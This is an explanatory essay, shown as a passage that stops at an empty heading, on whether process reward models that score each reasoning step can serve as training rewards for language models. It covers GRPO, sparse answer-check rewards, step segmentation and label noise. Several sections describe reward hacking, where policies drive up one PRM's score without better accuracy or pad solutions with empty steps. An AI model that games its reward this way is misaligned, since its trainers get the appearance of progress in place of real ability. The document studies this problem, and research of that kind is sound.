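# Whether process reward models can be made robust enough to train on

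## Step scores, outcome rewards and the question in dispute

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that reads a language model's worked solution to a problem and scores each intermediate step, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward, which is more common, is a single score for the complete answer. Researchers developed PRMs mainly on mathematics problems, where PRMs have one well-documented strength, which is picking out a correct solution from many finished solutions to the same problem.

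The dispute is over using step scores for training. Reinforcement learning improves a language model by rewarding its better outputs, and a score for every step seems to give more information than a single score at the end. Most attempts to train on step scores have run into mislabelled steps or reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up while the model gets no better at the intended task. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, tried PRMs while developing its R1 reasoning model and dropped them in favour of checks on the final answer. Its reasons may apply to all PRMs or only to the ones it tried.

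### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's probabilities by repeating a loop. The policy samples several solutions to a problem, and a reward function assigns a number to each. The training algorithm converts that number into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the solution did than some baseline. It then makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of solutions with a negative advantage less likely.

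*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts most such methods into one formula. The update is a sum, over the tokens of the sampled solutions, of a coefficient multiplied by the change in the policy's parameters that would make that token more likely. The reward, which can come from a PRM or from a check on the final answer, affects the update only through the coefficient.

Where a problem has a known answer, the reward can be verifiable: a program compares the policy's final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the task is to write code, and returns 1 or 0. The same paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1. For each problem the policy writes a group of G solutions, which earn rewards r_1 to r_G. The advantage of solution i is

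A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in solution i takes A_i as its coefficient. Suppose G is 8 and two of the solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two right solutions get +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. A rare success gets the harder push.

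The full objective has two more parts: a clip that limits how much one update can gain by moving the policy, and a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of it. PPO, GRPO's predecessor, takes its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts from a partial solution how much reward is still to come. GRPO saves a good deal of memory by dropping the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy, but it needs many samples. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a solution's advantage under GRPO depends entirely on how it compares with the other solutions to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per question. The DeepSeek team's later paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports 16.

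### Why outcome rewards are sparse

If all the solutions in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem teaches the policy nothing. The penalty still pulls the policy toward its reference copy, so it can even drift in the meantime. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the odds. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each try, a group of G solutions carries no signal with probability

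p^G + (1 − p)^G

The term p^G is the chance that every solution is right. That outcome is mostly harmless, since the policy can already do the problem. The term (1 − p)^G is the chance that every solution is wrong. For p = 0.02 and G = 8, the two terms add up to about 85%. The table gives the total for a few other cases.

| Chance of solving the problem on one try | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
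| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 97% | 88% |

Extra samples help with a problem that the policy solves one time in fifty, but they do little for one that it solves one time in five hundred, and the policy has the most to learn from these harder problems. Such problems are common. Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, earned no reward at all. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the share was 41.7% before training and 39.3% after a full pass of GRPO. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, it fell from 79.2% to 77.5%.

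When a group does carry a signal, the signal is coarse, because all the tokens of a solution share one coefficient. If a solution has nine sound steps and a sign error in the tenth, GRPO lowers the probability of all ten. It also raises the probability of a bad argument that reaches the right number.

How much this matters depends on the policy at the start of training. R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, and its only rewards were rule-based checks on the answer and its format. So sparse rewards did not stop a very large model from improving. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the 2025 *Nature* version of the paper, the team reports that early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no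 meaningful gain on AIME, and that gains came only with models of 32 billion and more. The team attributes this to the small models falling into repetition and failing to make use of long chains of reasoning. The formula suggests that a weak model's low p on nearly every problem may also have contributed. If that is right, the need for a denser reward is greatest for weak policies and for problems at the edge of what a strong one can do.

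### Ranking answers and training on scores

A PRM could fix both problems. If it can detect that one failed solution was sound for seven steps and another went wrong at the first, the eight failed solutions no longer all receive the same reward, and training can penalize only the tokens in the faulty step.

An error rate that is tolerable when a PRM ranks finished answers can ruin training when its scores are used to update the policy. In ranking, the policy stays fixed. It writes N solutions, the PRM scores them, and the user keeps the top one, so a wrong score leads to one bad pick. (In a search, the PRM scores partial solutions and the policy continues the promising ones.) In training, the scores change the policy, which then generates the next solutions. Over thousands of updates, the policy shifts toward whatever the PRM overrates, including kinds of text that were absent from the PRM's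 own training data.

The best-known evidence for PRMs concerns ranking solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions to MATH problems with one step per line. Human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unwise step. For most of the dataset, they stopped at the first negative step. A PRM learns little from obvious mistakes, so the researchers mostly gave the labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong answers, and they retrained the PRM between rounds. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The PRM learned to predict these labels, and a solution's score was the product of the PRM's probabilities for its steps.

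Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) tested the PRM on 500 held-out problems, with 1,860 sampled solutions to each. In the conference version of the paper, choosing the solution that the PRM scored highest solved 78.2% of the problems. Choosing with an outcome model, which had learned only from whether final answers were right, solved 72.4%, and a majority vote among the solutions solved 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. That is mildly reassuring about robustness, because choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions favours any that the PRM overrates, but all 1,860 came from the same fixed generator. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, mostly in science and calculus, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the vote 61.3%.

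The team pointed out that the comparison was flawed because the outcome model had trained on a different and far larger set of solutions. They repeated the experiment with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using labels from the large PRM instead of human labels. Training on step labels again gave better results at every amount of data.

Lightman and colleagues kept the generator fixed throughout and chose not to train it with reinforcement learning, though they called that a natural next step. In a side experiment, they tried retraining the small model that selected solutions for labelling as new labels came in. The process was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. This matters for reinforcement learning because a PRM used as a live training signal would need similar retraining as the policy's output changes.

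DeepSeek made an early attempt to train a policy on step scores. Shao and colleagues compared GRPO with one score per solution to a version in which a PRM, trained on automatically generated labels, scores each step. They normalised the step scores across the group and gave each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the solution. The version with step scores did better on a policy of 1.3 billion parameters. But the single score also came from a learned reward model, so the experiment did not test whether step scores beat a plain check on the answer.

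### DeepSeek's three objections

The laboratory had changed its mind about PRMs by the time of R1. The supplement to the *Nature* paper lists them among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons.

The first is that a PRM scores steps, and the team found it hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. Lightman and colleagues had avoided the problem by training their generator to put one step on each line. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens on a single question, with reflection and changes of approach, and text like that has no obvious step boundaries.

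The second is labelling, because it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and people cannot label at scale. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates on 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions, whereas PRM800K contains 75,000. Nobody would need to label all 5.3 million, but a PRM would have to score them all correctly. The team gives a related reason for avoiding PPO's value model. In a long chain of reasoning, the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on, which makes it less feasible to predict the final reward from a partial response. A step label that estimates the chance of eventual success has the same problem.

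The last objection concerns training. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that introducing a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the PRM to keep up takes more compute and complicates the pipeline. This objection also applies to models that score outcomes, and the paper rules out all neural reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tend to hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general argument that a PRM, as a learned verifier, brings back for steps the "gameability and opacity" that verifiable rewards had removed for answers. The paper instead checks steps by program, against the declared type signature of each operation, which requires a task made of operations that have such signatures.

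Any learned scorer may well have errors that a policy could exploit. But the supplement's "inevitably" is justified only if the policy also finds those errors within the length of a real training run, and if exploiting them does more harm than the PRM's correct scores do good. Both are empirical questions. The supplement's support for the word is a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which examined over-optimisation of reward models in training on human preferences. None of the supplement's figures or tables describes a run with a PRM, so a reader cannot tell how good DeepSeek's PRM was or when its scores and the policy's accuracy began to diverge.

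The team was more careful than many who cite it. It prefaced its list of failures with the caveat that they do not imply that these approaches cannot produce effective reasoning models, and it granted that PRMs are good at reranking answers and guiding search. It concluded that, in its own experiments, the advantages of a PRM were limited relative to the computation the PRM added to large-scale training. That finding is much narrower than a claim that PRMs inevitably fail, and a better PRM or a way of using one that takes less computation could overturn it.

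### What "robust enough" would mean

A PRM can make mistakes and still be worth training on, but it must remain a useful guide when a policy is trained to maximise its scores. A fair test of this has two conditions. First, as the PRM's average reward for the policy's solutions rises, true accuracy must also rise throughout the training run, measured independently of the PRM, for example by checking answers to held-out problems. Second, the final policy must outperform one trained from the same starting point in the same way but without the PRM.

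Neither condition is enough alone. A run that ends early can beat its baseline just before reward stops tracking accuracy, and the PRM's usefulness then depends on someone judging when to stop. A PRM whose reward does track accuracy may still add nothing beyond a plain answer check. A strict comparison would also give the baseline the computation that the PRM used, for instance as extra samples per problem, which would address DeepSeek's complaint about overhead. Checked answers are an imperfect measure, since a wrong argument can end in the right number, but they are the measure that most experiments have.

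Agrawal and colleagues replaced the answer check with the product of a PRM's step scores and trained a policy on that alone. The PRM reward climbed quickly while the rate of right answers stayed nearly flat. The flat rate is weak evidence of failure, because they plotted it for a set of problems so hard that every method stayed near zero. Rescoring the outputs gave stronger evidence. The trained policy's solutions averaged 0.51 under the PRM that had trained it and 0.03 under a different PRM, Math-Shepherd, so the policy had learned to score well under one particular PRM.

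In the same work's benchmark results, the damage differed greatly between two policies trained with the same PRM. A policy of 1.5 billion parameters ended at 31% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, against 71% with ordinary GRPO. On a 500-problem sample of MATH it ended at 14% against 40%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy the gap nearly closed, to 92.0% against 92.3% on GSM8K and 61.0% against 61.7% on MATH. The larger policy did not collapse, but this result still fails the test, because training on the PRM gave no advantage over an answer check that takes almost no compute. Both policies are also far smaller than R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, so even a pass at this size would not show that a PRM could withstand training at DeepSeek's scale.

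## What counts as a step, and what it means for a step to be correct

DeepSeek's first objection is that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. Defining one involves two difficult decisions, where to divide the text and what a score for each piece means. The decisions are connected because some definitions of the score require clean divisions, while others work with almost any division.

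*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that takes a solution and returns a list of consecutive segments of its text, each paired with a reward. An outcome reward is the special case with one segment. Under this definition, how the solution is divided is part of the reward, so dividing it badly can spoil training even when the scoring is good.

### Where to cut

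The most common rule starts a new step at each blank line. This takes no extra work and suits short solutions in which each idea has its own paragraph. Long reasoning is messier, since the model may put "wait" on a line of its own, spread one calculation over six lines, or drop an approach halfway and start again. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that splitting at blank lines breaks up connected thoughts and produces so many pieces that labelling them becomes a burden. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that a PRM may give sound reasoning a low score only because it was split in an awkward place. Ordinary worked solutions have the problem too. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) found so many meaningless fragments in a standard set of maths solutions that they had a larger model mark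 the boundaries again.

Another option is to make the policy write in a fixed format, as Lightman and colleagues did with one step per line. Yang and colleagues removed the line breaks from about 2,000 long solutions, had a language model cut the text into self-contained units, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the result so that it marked step boundaries itself. This works well for collecting labelled data, but in reinforcement learning the policy can drift away from the format. The policy also controls how many steps a solution has, because it writes the separators.

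*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying sentence boundaries, line breaks and explicit step tags to divide reasoning into steps. The step rewards came from a model acting as judge, rules that matched intermediate values, and measures of the policy's uncertainty. None of these attempts gave a useful learning signal at any of three model sizes or on either of two datasets. The paper attributes the failure to the difficulty of designing a reward for each step, since a plausible reward for linear algebra looked very different from one for logical inference, so the choice of step boundaries may not be the cause.

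Many PRMs insert a special token after each step, which gives the network a fixed position at which to produce a score, but something else must still determine where each step ends. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* suggests two directions for future work: models could learn to place boundary tokens themselves, or a critic could continuously follow the policy's internal states and intervene when the reasoning goes off course.

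*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a solution into steps by a token budget, ignoring sentence ends and words such as "therefore". This does little harm in that paper because the scores measure how far the text so far has raised the model's confidence in the right answer, which is defined at every token. The same rule would not work for a PRM that judges whether each step is correct, because a cut can land in the middle of an equation.

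Agents work by calling tools, so their work divides more naturally into steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which studies data-analysis agents, treats the model's thought, its action and the result as one step.

### Three meanings of a step score

Let q be the problem and s_1 to s_t the steps so far. A step score may stand for any of three quantities:

Validity_t = P(step s_t is correct, given q and s_1, …, s_(t−1))

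Value_t = P(the final answer is right, given q and s_1, …, s_t, when the policy writes the rest)

Progress_t = Value_t − Value_(t−1)

Unlike its validity, a step's value depends on the model that finishes the solution as well as on the text, so it changes as the policy trains even if the text stays the same. Researchers usually estimate value by having a model complete the partial solution several times and counting the right answers, which gives a Monte Carlo label. Progress is defined in several ways. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses the log-probability that the model assigns to the right answer and credits a step only if it raises that number above every earlier level, so redundant later steps earn nothing.

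Papers use "PRM" both for models of validity and for models of value. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note both uses in a footnote to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* and choose validity. Chen and colleagues class Math-Shepherd, whose labels come from rollouts, as essentially a value model. In a comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, Math-Shepherd gave low scores to solutions that another PRM rated highly. Part of such a gap can come from the models scoring different properties.

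Chen and colleagues tested a validity model and a value model on PRMBench, which measures error detection. The validity model did better on early steps and the value model on later ones.

### The first-error convention

One example problem is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 2^100 because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The first four powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8 and 16, which leave remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1, and this pattern repeats every four powers. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 1.

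Now suppose the policy writes that the pattern repeats every three powers, and then writes, "100 leaves 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is the first remainder in the list, 2." The second step follows from the previous one but its conclusion is false, so a labeller could defend marking it correct or incorrect.

Most work on PRMs avoids the choice by caring only about the first error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the convention most plainly. They label partial solutions instead of single steps, writing y_t = 1 if the first t steps contain an error, and require that y_(t+1) ≥ y_t. Once a solution goes wrong, every extension of it is wrong. Their main analysis assumes reasoning that never corrects itself, though they argue that a simple transformation extends it to backtracking. The training objective that Gadetsky and colleagues give for a labelled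 solution whose first error is at step j has the same effect:

log P(first error at j) = log P(step j is wrong) + sum over t < j of log P(step t is right)

No step after j appears in the formula, so the training puts no constraint on the PRM's scores there.

The convention causes trouble when a model corrects itself. Yang and colleagues assembled two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer, one free of errors and the other containing mistakes that the model had later fixed. They measured how often three open PRMs judged the solutions to be right. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the clean set and 88% of the repaired set, Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd accepted 79% and 27%. Math-Shepherd's drop is odd because it is a value model, which should not penalize a mistake that the solver fixes. A likely reason is that the models used to produce its labels seldom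 corrected their own mistakes.

Such scores would discourage a policy from showing its corrections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that R1's habit of correcting itself would not have emerged if step rewards had controlled its reasoning too closely. That is plausible for a PRM that keeps scores low after an error even once the policy has corrected it, but much less plausible for one that rewards the correction.

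Yang and colleagues therefore wrote two rules for the steps after an error. A step that builds on the error is incorrect, and a step that fixes it or begins a sound new approach is correct. In the example, "the answer is 2" is incorrect, and "checking the list, it repeats every four" is correct. A reasoning model applied the rules to produce 1.7 million training samples for a 7-billion-parameter PRM. On 800 solutions labelled step by step with the help of OpenAI's o1 and human annotators, the new PRM reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83, against 0.77 for the best rival. Those test labels probably follow the new rules, which would favour the new PRM. Choosing among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems is a fairer test, since only the final answer counts, and the new PRM led on it by 81.6% to 77.8%.

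### Four test cases

Suppose that the policy gets the remainder problem right 80% of the time from the start (the figures here are invented for illustration). Four possible steps show how the meanings of "correct" differ.

The first is "7 is a prime number", which is true but useless. The second is the false claim that the pattern repeats every three powers. The policy that wrote it checks its work often enough to recover and reach the right answer 60% of the time. The third is "I will multiply out 7^100 in full and then divide by 5". The method is valid, but the number has 85 digits, and the policy succeeds only 5% of the time. The fourth is "Let me think about this carefully", which contains no claim, so a labeller looking only for errors will pass it by default.

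| Step | Validity | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid but useless | High | High (0.80) | Zero |
| Wrong, later repaired | Low | Fairly high (0.60) | Negative (−0.20) |
| Valid, on a path the policy cannot finish | High | Low (0.05) | Negative (−0.75) |
| Empty sentence | High, by default | High (0.80) | Zero |

Validity and value both give high scores to the two steps that contribute nothing. If a policy's reward is the sum of its step scores, it can increase that reward by writing more such steps, and some policies have collapsed into doing this during training. Progress rewards none of the four steps. Its terms cancel when summed, leaving the final value minus the starting value, so padding cannot raise the total.

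Progress has its own weaknesses. It penalises the long multiplication, which a policy with a calculator would finish easily. It is also noisy, because it is the difference between two estimates. If a researcher estimates a value near 0.8 from eight rollouts, the standard error is about 0.14. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 0.20, which is as large as the drop that the false claim caused.

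Researchers who want validity labels also disagree about the second case. The judge prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes the rest of the solution and instructs the judge to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. The judge can therefore use later reasoning to identify errors that the final answer would hide.

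### Attempts to combine the meanings

Chen and colleagues built a model, BiRM, that estimates validity and value together. They borrowed the idea from A*, a search algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to the estimated cost of the rest. BiRM has two output heads on one network and scores a partial solution as

f_t = g_t + β × h_t

where g_t combines the validity scores of the steps so far, h_t is the value, and β sets the balance. DeepSeek-V3 supplied the validity labels, and eight rollouts from each step supplied the value labels. A little of the third meaning got in as well, because the labelling prompt reserves "correct" for steps that help to solve the problem and has a separate mark, "unnecessary", for valid steps that do not.

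When choosing the best of many solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring by validity alone and by Math-Shepherd's value labels alone each gave an average accuracy of 66.3% over three maths test sets, while BiRM gave 68.3%. On 500 MATH problems, increasing the number of candidates from 128 to 512 lowered the validity model's accuracy from 60.3% to 58.4% and raised BiRM's from 62.4% to 63.4%. This suggests that wrong solutions that score well on one signal less often score well on both. But the researchers set β separately for each base model and test set, at values from 1.0 to 3.5, which may account for some of BiRM's lead. The experiments cover only selection and search, so they don't show whether the sum of the two signals would remain reliable as a training reward.

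*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) separates the meanings of correctness into two stages. Its PRM first predicts whether a step contains particular types of error, such as a conflict with the question or earlier steps, and then uses those predictions to estimate how useful the step is for reaching a solution.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, keep validity and drop the rule that an error is permanent. In their model a partial solution is in one of two states, valid or containing an unresolved error. For each step the PRM predicts a break probability a_t, that the step spoils a valid state, and a repair probability c_t, that it mends an invalid one. The probability p_t that the solution is valid after step t is then

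p_t = p_(t−1) × (1 − a_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) × c_t

with p_0 = 1. On the remainder problem, the sound first step might leave p at 0.98. The false claim, with a break probability of 0.9, takes it down to about 0.10. If the next step corrects the claim and gets a repair probability of 0.9, p returns to 0.90. With repair fixed at zero, as the first-error convention requires, p would stay at 0.09.

The human labels in PRM800K mostly stop at the first error, so the PRM has to learn about repair largely from whole solutions labeled only by whether the answer was right. When such a solution gets the right answer after a step the PRM scores as wrong, the training loss raises the repair probabilities of later steps.

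In best-of-N selection the method barely beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, by 74.4% to 74.1%, although Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had far more step labels. The gap was larger in guided search, where the method scored 79.8% to 75.8% on MATH problems in the widest search. Gan and colleagues also trained a policy, using the PRM only on problems where all eight sampled solutions had failed. The policy averaged 65.4% over six maths benchmarks, against 63.0% for GRPO with the answer check alone. With repair disabled it averaged 63.2%, so nearly all of the gain depended on forgiving errors that were later corrected.

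However, the gain came from a single benchmark, AIME, where the new method scored 38.9% and GRPO scored 23.3%. Across the other five benchmarks, GRPO was slightly ahead, 70.9% to 70.7%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a result that depends on it needs repeating.

The learned probabilities are also a little strange. The influence of the previous state on the next is 1 − a_t − c_t, and its median was 0.09, so a typical step's break and repair probabilities add up to about 0.91. Where the break probability is low, an ordinary sound step would therefore erase most of any earlier error. Some of this may be harmless, since the repair probability hardly affects the score while the solution is still valid. Even when the method works as intended, it handles only the second of the four cases, because the other three (the useless remark, the long multiplication and the empty sentence) leave a valid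 state valid.

### How far the objection holds

The objection is weak for school and competition maths, where solutions consist largely of separate claims and PRMs already rank solutions well even with rough step boundaries. Reasoning after an error can be labelled consistently under a fixed rule, and the results for Yang's rules and for the repair probability suggest that such a rule is worth having. Useless and empty steps remain a problem, but they are easy enough to identify as steps.

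The objection is much stronger for free-form reasoning, at least against PRMs that score validity. A passage in which a model weighs two interpretations and leans towards one may contain no claim that is right or wrong by itself. Scoring value or progress avoids this problem because the text can be divided anywhere, but estimating either one requires a checkable final answer. If there is one, an outcome reward is already available, and the PRM has to improve on it. Otherwise, researchers still have to judge validity in text without clear steps.

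For agents, step boundaries are easy to identify, but correctness is harder to judge. A database query that returns nothing may be a mistake, or it may rule out a hypothesis. Estimating the step's value would in principle tell these cases apart, but it requires restoring the environment to its state at that step and finishing the task several times. That is easy if the agent is working on a copy of a spreadsheet, but impossible once it has sent an email.

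## How step labels are made and how often they are wrong

DeepSeek's second objection is that good step labels are hard to get. Researchers have still trained PRMs on labels from human annotators, rollout estimates, strong language models, and models that infer labels from their own probabilities with no outside check. Both the rate and the type of error vary widely between these sources. One experiment suggests that the type of error matters more than the rate when a policy trains on the PRM's scores.

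### Labels from people

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. They dropped about a quarter of the labels, which either served only for quality control or came from tasks the labeller could not finish. They hired only labellers who agreed with the team's own reference labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test. Because 75% was the minimum, the dataset's true error rate is probably below 25%, but even on competition maths the team had to allow for a good deal of disagreement.

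Human labels also set the standard for judging every other kind. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of 3,400 solutions, written by language models, to problems from four sources of rising difficulty: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the solution as free of errors. A scorer has to find exactly the same step. If E is the share of faulty solutions in which it does so, and C is the share of sound solutions that it passes, its score is

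F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

This formula gives a low score to a scorer that passes everything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model asked to judge the GSM8K solutions, passed all the error-free ones but located only 15.5% of the errors, so its F1 was 26.8.

The annotators also found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This is an argument for PRMs, since an answer check would reward all of those flawed solutions in full. It is also a problem for automatic labeling that treats every step of a right-answer solution as correct. That assumption does little harm on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it puts at least one false label in about half of the right-answer solutions.

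A second benchmark, PRMBench, tests for particular kinds of error. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model alters worked solutions to plant errors, people verify the result, and the errors fall into three categories: simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. PRMBench gives a more detailed diagnosis than ProcessBench, but planted errors may not resemble the errors a policy makes on its own.

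### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human annotation with Monte Carlo labels. A language model, called the completer, finishes the solution several times from each step. The step's label can be the share of completions that succeed (a soft label), or 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise (a hard label). Hard labels are common, and the noise studies described below all start from them.

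A PRM trained on such labels can improve a weak policy. *Math-Shepherd* reports that step-by-step PPO raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

The method needs a known answer for every problem and a lot of computation. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 80 completions. One visual reasoning dataset has 3.17 million labelled steps with 16 rollouts each, or about 51 million completions.

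The hard rule makes two kinds of mistake, and simple arithmetic shows how large they can be. Let r be the chance that the completer reaches the right answer from a given step. With N rollouts,

P(step is marked correct) = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Suppose a step is valid but the problem is so hard that the completer solves it in only 5% of rollouts. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95^8, so the rule marks the valid step wrong 66% of the time. If a step is wrong but the completer corrects the error in 10% of rollouts, at least one of the eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^8, so the rule marks the wrong step correct 57% of the time.

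| Rule for marking a step correct | Valid step (r = 5%) marked wrong | Wrong step (r = 10%) marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 8 rollouts succeeds | 66% | 57% |
| Any of 16 succeeds | 44% | 81% |
| Any of 64 succeeds | 4% | over 99% |
| At least 2 of 8 succeed | 94% | 19% |

Using more rollouts or a stricter threshold fixes one mistake but makes the other worse. No rule based on r alone could label both steps correctly, because the wrong step has the higher success rate. Rollouts measure a step's value, as defined in the previous section, and the errors come from using that measurement as a label for validity.

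The more steps a correct solution has, the more likely it is that at least one will be mislabelled. Suppose a solution has ten steps, all correct, and the completer succeeds 30% of the time from each. All eight completions from a given step will fail only 6% of the time, but there is a 45% chance that this happens at one or more of the ten steps, so nearly half of such solutions would be labelled as having an error they don't contain. The long reasoning of a model like R1 has far more than ten steps.

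### Measured error rates

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure in *SCAN* on ProcessBench, which has human labels. They used 8 rollouts per step and took the first step with no successful rollout as the predicted error. The labels were wrong 56.2% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer and 51.8% of the time with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

The completer also made 16 fresh attempts at each question, and the share it got right was called its self-confidence. Labels that put the error too early came mostly from questions with low self-confidence, where the completer failed even from sound steps. The stronger Qwen model put the error too late mainly on questions it usually got right, because it kept correcting the mistake until more mistakes accumulated. Most of these late labels were within a few steps of the true error.

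*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard step labels from 7 Qwen models with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. The two agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on the model. A larger completer did not help. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1%, while a maths-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 66.5%.

One much lower error rate comes from outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) labels steps in writing software tests, and compares each step's success rate with that of the step before it. Human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels, or 10.2%. The comparison with the previous step may partly explain the lower rate. But each example had only three labels, and the reviewers were correcting existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

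### Repairing rollout labels

Ding and colleagues' remedy begins by keeping only the questions on which the completer has high self-confidence. On those questions, solutions with the right answer go into the dataset with every step marked correct and no rollouts at all. Solutions with the wrong answer get rollouts, and for the steps just before the first total failure the label becomes

label_t = min(c_t / SC, 1)

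where c_t is the share of rollouts from step t that succeed and SC is the self-confidence. If the completer normally solves a question 80% of the time and a step cuts that to 10%, the label is 0.125, where the hard rule would probably have given 1.

On ProcessBench, the share of wrong labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model. The method also needs little compute. A completer with 1.5 billion parameters produced 101,000 training samples in 174 GPU hours. The PRM trained on them had an average F1 of 56.8, against 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Training on 197,000 samples, made with two more completers, raised the score to 59.1.

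These averages conceal how often the PRM with 197,000 samples rejects sound solutions to hard problems. On OlympiadBench it found 44.2% of the errors, compared with 35.7% for the PRM with human labels, but it passed only 47.8% of the sound solutions, compared with 87.3%. A policy trained on it would often be penalized for good work on hard problems. The cleaning also discards questions that are difficult for the completer, and difficult questions are where a PRM could add the most to an answer check. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot catch a bad step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

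The noise-aware method keeps the hard questions and tries to correct the two kinds of mistake separately. For wrong steps that the completer repaired, it uses the judge described in the previous section and counts a successful rollout as a failure if it had to correct the step. This raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3% in the configuration that produced the training data, although the gain reached ten points in another configuration. For valid steps that the completer could not finish, the method uses the PRM itself. It trains the PRM on the filtered labels, replaces any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a threshold, and trains again, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

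Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 after retraining. The researchers justify overwriting labels by arguing that few errors remain after filtering, so when the PRM sharply disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the prediction. That looks optimistic with about 30% of the labels still wrong. Overwriting could in principle reinforce the PRM's most confident mistakes, though the benchmark results suggest that it did more good than harm.

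The gain was smaller when the PRM was used to choose the best of eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter policy. Choosing with the PRM trained on raw labels gave 71.5% accuracy, worse than taking the policy's single most likely answer (72.7%). The final PRM reached 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote (75.8%). The researchers did not train a policy on the final PRM.

### Low-scoring steps in visual reasoning

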